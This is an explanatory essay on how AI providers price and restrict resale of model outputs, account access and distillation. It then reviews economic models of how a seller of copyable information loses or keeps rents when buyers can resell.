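# Resale of AI model outputs and access: what it does to a provider's profits and to its incentive to police resellers

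## What does an AI company sell, and what can its customers resell?

AI providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop large AI models that write text, produce software and analyse data on request, and charge customers to use them. Some customers resell part of what they bought: a program the model wrote, access to their account, or a new model trained on the original model's answers. Providers allow some kinds of resale and forbid others. Resale affects providers' income. It also affects safety, because providers reserve certain abilities of their strongest models for vetted customers, and a reseller can pass those abilities to unvetted people.

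### How a request becomes a bill

Most software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive the model's outputs. Each request includes an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to charge. The provider's servers split the text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and run the model on them. The model generates its answer one token at a time, doing further calculation for each, and the servers send the text back. The model itself stays on the provider's machines, or on those of a cloud company that hosts it, so customers receive its answers but can't run it themselves.

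AI companies usually charge per token. OpenAI has separate rates for input tokens, stored ("cached") input tokens and output tokens. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. At those rates, a customer who submits 20,000 tokens of faulty code and gets back 5,000 tokens of repairs pays 16 cents for the input and 20 cents for the output, and pays the same 36 cents again for each further request of that size.

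With a flat monthly subscription, a customer pays the same for ten questions as for several hundred, up to the provider's usage limit, so the provider earns nothing extra from heavier use. Such a plan makes money only if enough subscribers use less than they pay for.

Large customers negotiate their own terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the published rates apply unless the two sides agree otherwise. The version of OpenAI's Services Agreement that the US government approved in April 2026 allows for minimum commitments that the customer generally cannot cancel, and for discounts that OpenAI may withdraw if the customer buys less. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) describes one such contract. ServiceNow, which sells software to large companies, signed for three years and reportedly promised OpenAI a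 certain amount of revenue, with the final value depending on how many of ServiceNow's own customers use the models.

Every answer takes processor time and electricity, however the customer is billed. Computing and infrastructure costs equalled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 251% in the first quarter of 2025, according to the prospectus it filed before listing its shares (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). These company-wide figures don't give the cost of a single answer, but they suggest that computing costs are too large to ignore, whereas one might ignore the cost of sending someone a song.

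### Rent, and goods that a buyer can copy

In economics, rent is income above the cost of supply. A seller can earn it when buyers have no close alternative. In the code repair example, suppose the computing costs the provider 10 cents. At a price of 36 cents, the provider earns a rent of 26 cents. If a rival then offers an equally good repair for 12 cents, the provider has to cut its price to about 12 cents, and its rent falls to about 2 cents.

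Not all of the 26 cents is profit, since the provider also has to recover what it spent on training the model. (Economists sometimes call this kind of income quasi-rent.) The distinction hardly matters for resale, because the provider has already spent the training money when a reseller appears and loses 26 cents on every sale the reseller takes away.

How much rent a reseller can take depends on the kind of good. Reselling a loaf of bread doesn't create another loaf, and nobody can resell a haircut, because the next customer needs the barber's time too. A replicable good, such as a recipe or a data file, is one that its buyer can use, copy at almost no cost and sell to others. The buyer can sell copies and keep the original, so every buyer could compete with the seller. Bargaining theorists have shown that, under certain conditions, even a monopolist earns almost nothing further from such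 a good once one buyer has it and can resell it.

AI providers don't fit neatly into any of these. Answering a request is a service, since each new request needs the provider's computers just as each new haircut needs the barber. But the service usually delivers text or code, which is a replicable good.

### An output, access, or a copy

The most obvious thing a customer can resell is an output, meaning a text, program or other result that the model has already produced. Suppose the customer who paid 36 cents for the repaired code sells it to a hundred other firms. Each new copy costs the reseller almost nothing, and the provider receives only the original 36 cents. How much the provider loses depends on whether those firms would otherwise have asked the model themselves. Many outputs, such as an analysis of one firm's invoices, have no second buyer. But a finished program may have thousands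 of buyers, and so may an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, its Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel.

A customer can also resell access, by forwarding other people's requests to the model through its own account. A relay is a service that does this without the provider's permission. If a hundred buyers send different questions through a relay, the provider has to compute every answer and bear the cost. Its revenue depends on how the relay's account is billed. On an account billed per token, a hundred requests the size of the code repair bring in $36, the same as the provider would earn from a hundred direct customers at the listed price. On a flat subscription, the provider earns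 only the monthly fee, however much computing the requests use.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. It requires answers in bulk. TechSpot describes it as an attempt to harvest them in large volumes, and Anthropic built Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, to monitor for it. If a customer bought a million answers at 36 cents each, the provider would take in $360,000. After that, the owner of the new model pays for the computing whenever somebody uses it, and the provider receives nothing. The customer never gets the original model, and the new one may be a good deal worse, so "copy" is a loose word for it. But unlike a stock of saved outputs, the new model can answer questions that nobody has yet put to the original.

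### What the contracts allow

Providers generally let customers resell outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI both agree in their business terms that the customer owns the outputs, and ownership ordinarily includes the right to sell. But OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) limit the spoken answers of ChatGPT, its consumer chatbot, to non-commercial use and forbid users to distribute them as recordings. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose the output of some unfinished products to third parties, though Google exempts a list of models.

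Providers authorise a good deal of resale of access as part of their ordinary business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude Fable 5.2 to their cloud customers. OpenAI's agreement covers customers who buy through an authorised reseller and pay that reseller's invoices. Anthropic and OpenAI also let customers build products on their models and offer those products to the public. A firm that sells a legal research tool running on Claude is in a sense selling Claude's answers to its users, and Anthropic expressly permits this.

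Outside those channels, the terms restrict resale. Anthropic's business customers may not resell the service "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", and its consumer terms also prohibit resale. OpenAI's business customers may not resell or lease access to their accounts, or buy, sell or transfer API keys. Under OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms*, customers may not sell, trade or give away prepaid credits.

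All three companies prohibit customers from using their models to develop competing ones. Anthropic bars customers from using its service to train competing AI models or to help anyone else do so. OpenAI forbids using outputs to develop models that compete with its products, with a narrow exception for tools that sort or classify data and that the customer keeps to itself. Google included a similar clause in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) and kept it in the March 2026 version, according to the summary in *Gemini API Terms of Service* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. A customer may therefore own an output and still breach the contract by training a competing model on it.

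These clauses don't fully separate a product from plain resale. An app that passes each question to the model unchanged and displays the reply under a new logo is hard to classify. OpenAI defines a customer application as one that integrates with its API, without saying how much the application has to add. Contracts also bind only the people who agreed to them. Anthropic can suspend an account that resells without approval, but it may have no agreement with the reseller's customers.

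Providers mostly let customers resell outputs, which pays the provider once for any number of copies, but forbid them to resell access, which may pay it in full every time. This is odd if lost sales are the only concern. Providers probably allow the resale of outputs because customers would otherwise have less reason to buy them. A software firm, for example, has little use for code that it can't ship to its own clients. The ban on reselling access protects the provider's prices and also its knowledge of who is using the model. Anthropic requires customers to help it verify their identity and their use of the service, but this is much less useful if a customer is passing access to several thousand people Anthropic doesn't know.

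### Restricted access

A customer's identity matters most where a provider restricts a model or capability to customers it has vetted, or to certain countries. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. In the current generation, Fable 5.2's safeguards often send questions about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model, but security teams and life scientists can apply to verification programmes for fuller access. According to Axios, OpenAI similarly limits unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

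Anthropic's stated reason is that, without safeguards, people could use a model this capable to mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Its reasons for restricting access by country are more mixed. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended Anthropic's ban to any firm more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the firm itself operates. Anthropic argued that governments there can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, which is a security concern. It also argued that the firms could distil its models and compete with American developers, which is at least partly a concern about its own market.

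An unvetted user is someone who uses restricted access without passing the provider's checks. Any of the three kinds of resale could help an unvetted user. A vetted customer might sell an exploit the model wrote, or rent out its account to people who want to write their own. A distilled model might keep some of the restricted ability without any of the original safeguards, and run on computers the provider cannot monitor.

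Policing resale costs money, because the provider has to find unauthorised resellers, block them and deter others. How much it spends presumably depends in part on how resale affects its income, which raises two questions. Does resale destroy the provider's rents? And if it does, or if some resellers cost the provider nothing, does the provider have less reason to police resale that gives unvetted users access to restricted capabilities?

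## Why does a seller of information lose her rents once a buyer can resell?

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described two difficulties in selling information. The first is that a buyer can't tell what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost". The second is that any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost, so a single customer can end the seller's monopoly by reselling it.

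Arrow thought the law could help only in part, because people who use information tend to reveal it, employees carry it from one firm to another, and it is hard to define where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. Without legal protection, the owner can keep a monopoly only by using the information herself, and her customers might use it better. Arrow also saw an advantage in information spreading, since once it exists, society gains most if everybody can have it for the cost of passing it on. But a person who expects to earn nothing from information has little reason to find it.

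### Who can trade with whom

Arrow did not work out how far a second seller would push down the price. Polanski (2007), in *A decentralized model of information pricing in networks*, found that this depends on who can trade with whom. In his model, people bargain in pairs over information that can be copied. The price is zero if the pair belongs to a closed loop of trading relationships, because the loop gives the buyer a second route to the same information. Otherwise the price is proportional to what the information is worth to the buyer, including what he can earn by reselling it.

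Manea (2021), in *Bottleneck links, essential intermediaries, and competing paths of diffusion in networks*, derived a formula for the seller's total profit. A single seller profits from a buyer only if the information can reach him by exactly one route. Let w be the share of the gain that a seller gets in each deal. She receives w times the buyer's value if she deals with him directly, w² times if one reseller stands between them, w³ times if two do, and so on.

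Suppose w is one half and three buyers each value the information at $1 million. If they can buy only from the seller and can't trade with each other, she earns $1.5 million. If they form a chain, where the first buys from her and each of the others buys from the one before, she earns $875,000. If they can all trade with each other, she earns nothing.

In the chain, resellers are useful to the seller because they bring her money from two buyers she can't reach herself. Economists call this indirect appropriability. Liebowitz, who coined the term in 1985, used it to explain why photocopiers had not harmed journal publishers' profits. Manea recounts that publishers responded to photocopying by widening the gap between their prices for libraries and for individuals.

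Manea expects sellers to do badly in most large social and economic networks because these contain so many loops. Small criminal networks, such as rings of insider traders, are an exception because they have few connections. A seller in one can indirectly earn a significant profit from people she never meets.

Polanski and Manea both assumed that traders don't mind waiting, and both concentrated on markets in which any pair that can trade may do so when it meets. A seller might do better by turning some buyers away, and the outcome could be different if traders were even slightly impatient.

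*Reselling information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2024) studies markets in which everyone can trade with everyone and traders are somewhat impatient. In any equilibrium where behaviour depends only on who has the information, the seller earns at most the rent from a single buyer in the limit as meetings become very frequent. The paper also describes a way around this problem that relies on payment in advance.

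In *Communication networks, externalities and the price of information*, Polanski compared his earlier model with Manea's and with a draft by Ali and colleagues. He reported that where the three models overlap, their results match at least qualitatively, both when everyone can trade with everyone and when buyers can trade only with the seller. His example of the first case is software under the General Public Licence, which lets each buyer copy and distribute the program.

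### One seller and two buyers

*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022), a working paper that preceded the article, begins with the smallest possible case. Suppose Ann has worked out how to fire pottery kilns with much less fuel. The method is worth $1 million each to Bob and Carl, who run potteries in different countries and don't compete. Explaining it costs Ann nothing, so all her income from it is rent. In the formulas, 1 stands for $1 million.

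Each pair meets at random times and can make a deal when it does. A given pair meets at rate λ (lambda), and r measures how impatient people are. If r is 0.1 a year, $1 due in a year is worth about 90 cents today. Only the ratio λ/r affects the price. If r is 0.1 a year and the ratio is 10, a given pair meets about once a year.

Ali and colleagues assume Nash bargaining, in which two people who meet will trade if trading leaves them jointly better off than waiting. They split the gain, equally in this example, so the price depends heavily on what each could expect to get after walking away.

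If Bob and Carl can't resell, Ann bargains with each of them separately. If Ann and Bob delay a deal at a price of p million dollars, Ann loses a small fraction of p, and Bob loses the same fraction of 1 − p. The two losses are equal only when p is 1/2, so Bob pays $500,000. Carl pays the same, and Ann earns $1 million in all.

Now suppose that Bob and Carl can also trade with each other, and that Bob already has the method. Carl can get it from Ann or from Bob. To find the price, Ali and colleagues use γ (gamma) = λ/(r + 2λ), which is the value today of $1 that Ann will receive only if she meets Carl before Bob does. When meetings are frequent, γ is close to one half, because Carl is equally likely to meet Ann or Bob first and the wait is short.

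If Ann sells to Carl now, she gets p. If she lets him go, she gets p only if she is the next to meet him, and that prospect is worth γp. So she gains p(1 − γ) by selling now. Carl gets 1 − p if he buys now. If he waits, he can buy at the same price from whichever of them he meets first, which is worth 2γ(1 − p) to him. So he gains (1 − p)(1 − 2γ) by buying now. An equal split means that

p(1 − γ) = (1 − p)(1 − 2γ),

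and therefore

p(2) = (1 − 2γ)/(2 − 3γ).

The 2 in p(2) is the number of people who can sell. In slides for a talk on *Reselling Information*, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun simplify the price to r/(2r + λ). The price is 0.333 when λ/r is 1, 0.083 when it is 10, and 0.0098 when it is 100. When λ/r is 100, Carl pays $9,800 for information worth $1 million to him.

The price is low because Ann has much more to lose than Carl if they fail to agree. Take λ/r = 10, and suppose she holds out for $500,000. If they don't make a deal, she loses about $262,000 on average, because Bob may well reach Carl first. Carl loses only about $24,000, because he has to wait about six months for his next chance to buy.

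Carl meets Ann and Bob one at a time and loses something by waiting, so it isn't obvious that competition between them will push the price to zero. It would if he could get them into the same room, where they would undercut each other as in Bertrand's textbook model of price competition. Diamond showed in 1971 that even a small loss of this kind can let competing sellers charge as much as a monopolist, because no buyer finds it worthwhile to go on to the next seller. According to Ali and colleagues, Carl avoids the monopoly price because he has some bargaining power, and even a little is enough.

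If buyers have only a little bargaining power, though, the price falls slowly as meetings become more frequent. The appendix to the working paper gives a formula for any bargaining share w. If sellers took 99% of the gain in each deal instead of half, Carl would still pay about $495,000 at λ/r = 100, and the price would approach zero only if meetings were far more frequent.

### Why the first buyer won't pay either

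So far we have assumed that Bob already has the method. When neither buyer has it, the low price the second buyer will pay affects how much the first is willing to pay. Suppose everyone expects Ann to sell to whichever buyer she meets first, and she meets Bob and asks for $400,000. Meetings are frequent, so reselling to Carl would bring Bob almost nothing. If Bob accepts, he gains $600,000.

If Bob refuses, Ann has about an even chance of meeting Carl next and selling to him. Bob can then get the method almost free and gain close to $1 million. Otherwise Ann comes back to Bob, who can still buy for $400,000 and gain $600,000. Refusing is worth about $800,000 on average, so he refuses.

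The same goes for any other positive price p. Bob and Carl each get 1 − p from buying now and about 1 − p/2 from waiting. So as meetings become more frequent, the price of the first sale also falls towards zero, and Ann earns almost nothing from either of them.

Solving Ali and colleagues' equations for particular meeting rates shows how quickly this happens. In the table, a given pair's average wait assumes r = 0.1 a year, and Ann's income is her expected total at the outset, discounted for waiting time.

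| λ/r | Average wait for a given pair to meet | Price of the first sale | Price of the second sale | Ann's income with resale | Ann's income without resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 year | 0.222 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 0.029 | 0.0098 | 0.034 | 0.99 |

When people meet once in ten years, resale hardly reduces Ann's income. The first buyer pays a little over half of what the method is worth to him, because he can hope to resell it at a decent price and might wait years for a better offer. When people meet about every five weeks, resale cuts her income by about 97%.

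### Selling to one buyer first

Ann can do better by refusing to sell to Carl until Bob has bought, provided all three of them know she will do this. Bob can no longer hope that Carl will buy first and bring the price down. He therefore bargains as if he were the only buyer and pays $500,000, half of what the method is worth to him. Ann and Bob then compete to supply Carl, who pays almost nothing.

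No contract prevents Ann from selling to Carl early, so Bob will believe in the arrangement only if she and Carl wouldn't want to break it when they met. If meetings are frequent, they wouldn't want to. Trading at once would give them $1 million to share, the method's value to Carl, and Ann could expect almost nothing from Bob afterwards. If they wait, Ann gets $500,000 from Bob and Carl soon gets a method worth $1 million almost free, for a combined $1.5 million. Carl therefore can't offer Ann any price today that would leave both of them better off than waiting.

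This works only if the parties lose little by waiting. In their slides, Ali and colleagues put the threshold at a λ/r of about 5. At λ/r = 1, Ann and Carl would rather trade immediately, so Bob has no reason to believe that Ann will hold out. At λ/r = 10 she can hold out, which raises her expected income from 0.25 to about 0.49, still only a little over half of the 0.91 she would earn if she could prohibit resale.

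Manea found the same two outcomes for a seller and two buyers who are perfectly patient. The seller earns either nothing or her usual share from one buyer. In the rest of his analysis, he mostly excluded the second outcome, in which she turns a buyer away, by requiring every pair that can trade to do so with some probability. This is why his general formula gives her zero when everyone can trade with everyone, while Ali and colleagues allow her the share from one buyer.

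### Any number of buyers

Whether Ann sells to the first buyer she meets or holds out for Bob, everyone in these examples acts only on who has the information at the time. Whether Carl gave Ann money last month makes no difference to her. Economists call this kind of behavior Markovian. It is also an equilibrium, because people's expectations turn out to be right and no pair passes up a deal that would make the two of them better off together. In a Markovian equilibrium nobody pays in advance, because a payment alone wouldn't change how the seller behaves later.

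Ali and colleagues prove four propositions about Markovian behaviour in markets with any number of buyers, and a fifth about payment in advance. Each buyer values the information at v. A seller's bargaining weight w, her share of the gain in each deal, is between 0 and 1.

In Proposition 1, the price depends on how many pairs are willing to trade. If more than one pair is willing, now and at every later stage, the price tends to zero as meetings become more frequent. If only one pair is willing, the two bargain as if they were alone, and the seller gets wv, adjusted for what either of them can expect to earn from later sales. Proposition 2 shows that if meetings are frequent enough, there is always an equilibrium in which every possible pair trades as soon as it meets.

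The main negative result, Proposition 3, is that once at least two parties have the information, its price tends to zero in every Markovian equilibrium, no matter how the seller chooses whom to deal with. Under Proposition 4, a lone seller can still choose one buyer and refuse to sell to the others until that buyer has bought. The first buyer pays close to wv, and the price to everyone else tends to zero.

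With n buyers, the seller would therefore earn n·wv if she could prohibit resale, and at most about wv if she can't. If there are 100 buyers, v is $1 million and w is 1/2, she gets at most about $0.5 million instead of $50 million. If she drove a harder bargain and w were 0.9, she would still get at most about $0.9 million instead of $90 million.

The buyers keep the rest. With w at 1/2, 99 of them pay almost nothing for something worth $1 million to each, and the chosen buyer keeps half its value, so together they keep about $99.5 million of the $100 million that the information is worth. No value is lost at this stage. The harm comes earlier, as Arrow feared, when Ann decides whether to look for the method. If it had cost $2 million to discover, she would have had no financial reason to look for it, even though the buyers would have gained many times that amount. Ali and colleagues conclude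 that sellers without protection from resale have little incentive to acquire information, even if they are monopolists.

### Why the price collapses however many buyers remain

The proof of Proposition 3 is by induction, working backwards from the point where a single buyer remains. Everyone else can then supply him, and he and any supplier he meets do better to trade at once than to wait. He therefore has at least two willing suppliers, and by Proposition 1 the price tends to zero.

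Now suppose that the price is known to collapse whenever ten or fewer buyers remain, and consider a market with eleven. If more than one pair is willing to trade, Proposition 1 applies again and the proof is finished. At least one pair must be willing to trade, because otherwise nobody would ever gain anything, and any supplier and buyer could do better by trading.

There can't be only one willing pair. If Ann and Bob were the only one, they would bargain as if alone, so Bob would pay about wv and keep (1 − w)v. But the proposition starts from at least two holders, so somebody besides Ann, say Dora, also has the information. Dora has no willing customer at present, and the price will be close to zero once Bob has bought, so she expects to earn nothing. If Bob met Dora, they would trade, because a sale would create a value of v, which is more than the (1 − w)v they could otherwise expect between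 them. The price therefore falls close to zero with eleven buyers too, and the same reasoning covers twelve, thirteen and any larger number.

The argument depends on Dora also having the information. If Ann is the only person who has it, Bob can't buy it from anyone else, so she can still charge him for the first sale.

Ali and colleagues note that the proof also holds if some buyers value the information more than others, or if bargaining strength varies from pair to pair. They conjecture that prices also collapse after the first sale when people do take account of past payments.

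### The seller's part in her own loss

Ann loses her rents partly because Bob can resell and partly because she can go on selling too. After Bob has bought, she can't stop herself from competing with him for Carl's money, and everyone knows this in advance.

Manea gives an example that separates the effect of Ann's freedom to sell from the effect of Bob's. Suppose Ann can no longer deal with Carl, but Bob can still resell to him. Bob is now Carl's only possible supplier and can charge him $500,000. This makes the method worth $1.5 million to Bob, who pays Ann half of that, $750,000. When she could sell to both of them, she could get at most about $500,000, so losing Carl as a customer raises her earnings even though Bob still resells.

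This is a commitment problem, meaning Ann would gain if she could bind herself in advance. Manea compares it to one Ronald Coase described in 1972. A monopolist who sells something durable wants to charge a high price today. But her customers know she will later cut the price to reach the people who refused, so they wait, and she has to sell cheaply from the start. Ann's problem is harder to solve because Bob would have to commit too. According to Ali and colleagues, a seller might keep a substantial part of the value if she had a permanent exclusive right to sell, or if every holder of the information could commit to selling it only once.

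The model also assumes that Bob can copy the method instantly and for free. *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* concludes that innovators who face competition earn smaller but still positive rents. Manea describes a model of this type in which users reproduce the good at a constant rate and rent out the copies. Copies are then scarce for a while, so whoever has the first ones can presumably charge for them.

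The model also assumes that Bob isn't harmed if Carl learns the method. If their two potteries competed, Bob might prefer to keep the fuel savings to himself, and Ann would have less reason to fear that he would resell. Ali and colleagues leave such effects out, but cite 1986 work by Muto on how these effects can deter buyers from reselling.

The limit of one buyer's rent also applies only if nobody's behaviour depends on past payments. If Ann and her customers keep track of who has paid, she can collect from most of them before she reveals anything.

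## How can a seller keep her rents although buyers can resell?

Ali and colleagues describe an arrangement, which they call the prepay equilibrium, in which Ann earns nearly as much from Bob and Carl as if she could prohibit resale. Ann first takes money from one buyer and gives him nothing for it. She then sells the method to the other buyer at full price, and the buyer who paid first gets it afterwards for almost nothing. Nobody signs a contract, and the arrangement works only because buyers can resell.

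### How the prepay equilibrium works

Everyone expects Ann to accept a prepayment from only one buyer. Suppose she meets Bob first, and he prepays $500,000 without receiving the method. Ann then refuses to sell to Bob until Carl has bought. This puts Carl in the same position as the chosen first buyer in the earlier arrangement, so he pays $500,000. Bob then gets the method for almost nothing more. Ann has $1 million, and each buyer has paid half of what the method is worth to him.

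Bob's payment gives him no claim on Ann, so he has to rely on her self-interest. Once she has his money, her only remaining income is Carl's $500,000, which she can get only by giving Carl the method. After that Bob doesn't need Ann, because Carl will sell him the method too.

It is less obvious why Bob pays as much as $500,000. Prepaying saves him $500,000 because he avoids being the buyer who pays full price, but Ann wouldn't normally capture the whole saving. If she reserved the place for Bob, he would lose only time by refusing, and they would settle on $250,000. At that price Ann can expect a total of $750,000, including Carl's payment, and Bob keeps $750,000, so a delay hurts them equally.

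But Carl can take the place. If Bob refuses to prepay, there is about an even chance that Ann meets Carl next and takes his money instead, and Bob then has to buy the method at full price. Let p be the prepayment in millions of dollars. Bob gets 1 − p if he pays now. If he refuses, he gets 1 − p or 1/2 with equal probability. So he gains

(1 − p) − [½(1 − p) + ½ · ½] = ¼ − p/2

by paying now. Ann gains almost nothing by collecting today, since she will soon meet one of the two buyers anyway. Under an equal split, Bob's gain must also be close to zero, which puts p at about 1/2.

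These figures are the limits as meetings become very frequent. At λ/r = 100, the prepayment is about $470,000 and Ann's expected income is more than $950,000, close to the $990,000 she would earn if she could prohibit resale.

Ann has little reason to release the method early. Suppose Bob offers to buy it on the spot, before anyone has prepaid. The sale would give them $1 million to share, which is the method's value to Bob, but they would then compete to sell to Carl and earn almost nothing from him. If they keep to the arrangement, Ann can expect about $1 million and Bob about $500,000. Together that is $1.5 million, so no price for an immediate sale would leave both of them better off. Once Bob has prepaid, Ann has even less reason to give him the method early. He would pay almost nothing for it, because he can wait, and she would lose Carl's $500,000.

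Proposition 5 extends this to any number of buyers. In the earlier example with 100 buyers, Ann collects 99 prepayments and sells the method to the remaining buyer, which brings her total back to about $50 million. Ali and colleagues doubt that she could earn more by charging for the right to prepay. Prepaying leaves a buyer hardly better off than paying full price, so he would pay almost nothing for that right.

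### What prepayment requires

Ann has to know who her buyers are. If new potteries may open at any time, she cannot know how many prepayments to accept before she releases the method, and any pottery that opens after the release pays almost nothing.

Buyers also have to see who has paid. In a 2020 version of the paper, Ali and colleagues had the seller issue worthless tokens, one fewer than the number of buyers, to serve as the record. They later suggested a blockchain, a shared public ledger, on which Ann would post an address for payments. She couldn't profit by faking payments to herself, because every buyer expects to pay the same amount no matter how many others have paid. This is a proposal rather than a description of a market they had observed.

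The arrangement also suits a single, fixed item better than one that keeps changing. Bob prepays because he expects to eventually get the same method as Carl. If the method will be out of date by then, or Ann keeps releasing better versions, a cheap copy of the old one may not be worth waiting for.

The hardest requirement to meet may be that everyone expects the same equilibrium. Selling to whoever comes first is also an equilibrium in this market, and if Bob thinks Ann will do that, he has no reason to prepay. Prepayment also worsens Arrow's other problem, that a buyer can't judge information before he has it. Bob knows what the method is worth in the model, but in practice he would be paying half a million dollars for a method he hasn't seen, and a swindler with no method could collect 99 prepayments and disappear.

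AI providers also take money in advance, through prepaid credits and annual commitments, but these buy future service. A company with $10,000 of OpenAI credits can get $10,000 worth of requests processed, whether or not any other customer has paid. Bob's prepayment doesn't entitle him to anything from Ann, and is worth making only because somebody else will soon have the same item and sell it to him for almost nothing. If OpenAI's customers expected to get answers almost free from one another, they would have less reason to buy credits. OpenAI also has no reason to sell credits to every customer except one. A commitment can still protect revenue, because a customer who can't cancel owes the agreed minimum even if he later finds a cheap reseller.

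### Legal rights and contracts

Most sellers who worry about resale try to prohibit it, by means of a patent or a contract that a court would enforce.

The prohibition protects Ann only to the extent that she can detect a breach. Ali and colleagues concluded that smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, wouldn't help. Bob could explain the method to Carl in private, and the program couldn't impose a penalty because it would have no record of the conversation.

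Innovators seem to have limited faith in patents. *The dynamics of protection and imitation of innovations* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2011) cites a 1994 survey in which 34.8% of managers considered patents an effective way to profit from new products, while 51% said the same of secrecy. It also cites Moser's finding that 89% of the innovations at the 1851 world's fair had no patent. But secrecy mainly helps a firm that uses its own invention. Ann sells the method itself, so she can't keep it secret from her customers.

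### Charging the first buyer for later copies

A seller who can't prevent copying may be able to charge more for the original. Liebowitz used this idea, called indirect appropriability, to explain journal prices. Suppose everyone who buys a CD makes one cassette copy for the car. The CD is then worth more to each buyer, and the record company can raise its price to collect some of that added value.

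In *Copying and Indirect Appropriability*, Liebowitz (1985) studied photocopying using the prices that 80 economics journals charged libraries and individuals in 1959 and 1982.

Twenty years later, Liebowitz thought other economists had carried the idea too far. His *Economists' Topsy-Turvy View of Piracy* (2005) set out two conditions it depends on. First, whoever supplies the original for copying must get some of the value of the copies, as a library roughly does if its budget reflects how useful its readers find it. Second, either all buyers must make about the same number of copies, or the seller must be able to charge heavy copiers more.

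A made-up example shows why the second condition matters. Ten customers want a journal. Nine are individuals who would pay $20 each, and the tenth is a library that would pay $200 because its readers make so many photocopies. The publisher earns $200 if it charges everyone $20, and the same if it charges everyone $200, because then only the library buys. If it can charge the individuals $20 and the library $200, it earns $380.

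Liebowitz argued that file-sharing fails the basic condition because people who download a song pay nothing to the stranger whose computer it comes from. Commercial pirates do earn money from their copies, but it doesn't get back to the original seller, because Microsoft, for example, can't charge more for the one copy of Word that a pirate buys to make thousands.

Ann also can't charge Bob much extra for the chance to resell, because she competes with him to sell to Carl. The seller in Manea's chain of buyers doesn't have this problem.

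Real buyers may nevertheless pay more for the chance to resell than theory predicts. In *Two experiments on trading information goods in a network* (Hanaki, Kayaba and colleagues, 2023), people traded a copyable information good in a laboratory. The first sale fetched significantly more in a network where the buyer could become a competing reseller, although theory predicts it should fetch less. Perhaps buyers expected to resell and underestimated the competition they would face. If so, the effect might fade as they gained experience.

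### Can the first sale pay for the work?

In *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, the economists Boldrin and Levine go further, arguing that a creator can often recover her costs even if every buyer may immediately make and sell copies. At the start there is only one copy, so it is scarce and has a price even in a competitive market. Its buyer can make and sell copies, and so can the people who buy those. Each buyer pays for the income they expect from selling copies, so the price of the original includes all of this later income.

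In their simplest model, every copy turns into β (beta) copies by the next period. Let u′(k) be what people would pay to use one more copy for one period when k copies exist, and let δ (delta) be today's value of $1 due next period. The original then sells for

q₀ = u′(1) + (βδ)u′(β) + (βδ)²u′(β²) + …

and the creator goes ahead if q₀ is at least as large as her cost, C. However fast people copy, she gets at least u′(1), the value of using the only copy during the first period.

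Faster copying can even raise her income, depending on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is 2 at every price, a hundredfold increase in copies cuts the price to a tenth and multiplies revenue by ten. If it is 1/2, the same increase cuts the price to a ten-thousandth and revenue to a hundredth. Boldrin and Levine add that technology can also reduce the cost of creation. They cite an estimate that a sound studio's cost fell from $50,000 to $1,000 between 1992 and 2002, and they put the music industry's revenue loss from piracy at less than 20%.

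Klein, Lerner and Murphy replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2002. Liebowitz reports their objections that demand is unlikely to be so elastic at every price and that some buyers make far more copies than others. They calculated that the price would fall by 99.99% if people made 10,000 copies from each original in every period.

Liebowitz agreed but thought the model had a deeper flaw. Boldrin and Levine assume that whoever makes a copy gets paid for it, but most people who make copies don't. He also pointed out that buyers would expect the price to fall. If a song will cost half as much tomorrow, most people will wait a day, so the creator may never receive the high initial price that is supposed to reward her.

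Boldrin and Levine concede part of this. If copying becomes quicker as well as more prolific, the first period shrinks and the value of having the only copy during it falls to zero. They also note that demand must be inelastic near any quantity at which the price reaches zero. Ann's market is like this, because Bob and Carl want one copy each and nobody would pay for a third. So their argument is more convincing for goods that take time to reproduce, or that people keep finding new uses for as the price falls, than for a file that a few known buyers can copy in seconds.

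### Buyers who keep information from their rivals

Sometimes a buyer would rather not resell. Muto (1986), in *An Information Good Market with Symmetric Externalities*, studied how far information spreads from a monopolist when one person's having it changes its value to others. Nakayama (1991), in *Bargaining for an Information Good with Externalities*, examined the same kind of market, assuming that buyers may resell freely.

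Suppose Bob and Carl sell pots in the same town. The method is worth $1 million to Bob if he alone has it, but only $400,000 to each of them if both do. Bob would lose $600,000 in profit by selling it to Carl, and Carl would pay at most $400,000, so Bob doesn't resell it. Ann therefore doesn't have to compete with him and can sell the method to each of them for about $200,000.

Ann's $400,000 is much better than almost nothing, but it is less than the $500,000 Bob would pay if he trusted her never to sell to Carl. He has little reason to trust her, because she loses nothing when Carl gains, so the rivalry that keeps Bob from reselling to Carl doesn't restrain her. Nor does the rivalry keep Bob from reselling to a buyer in a distant town whose pots don't compete with his.

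### Imitators who wait for one another

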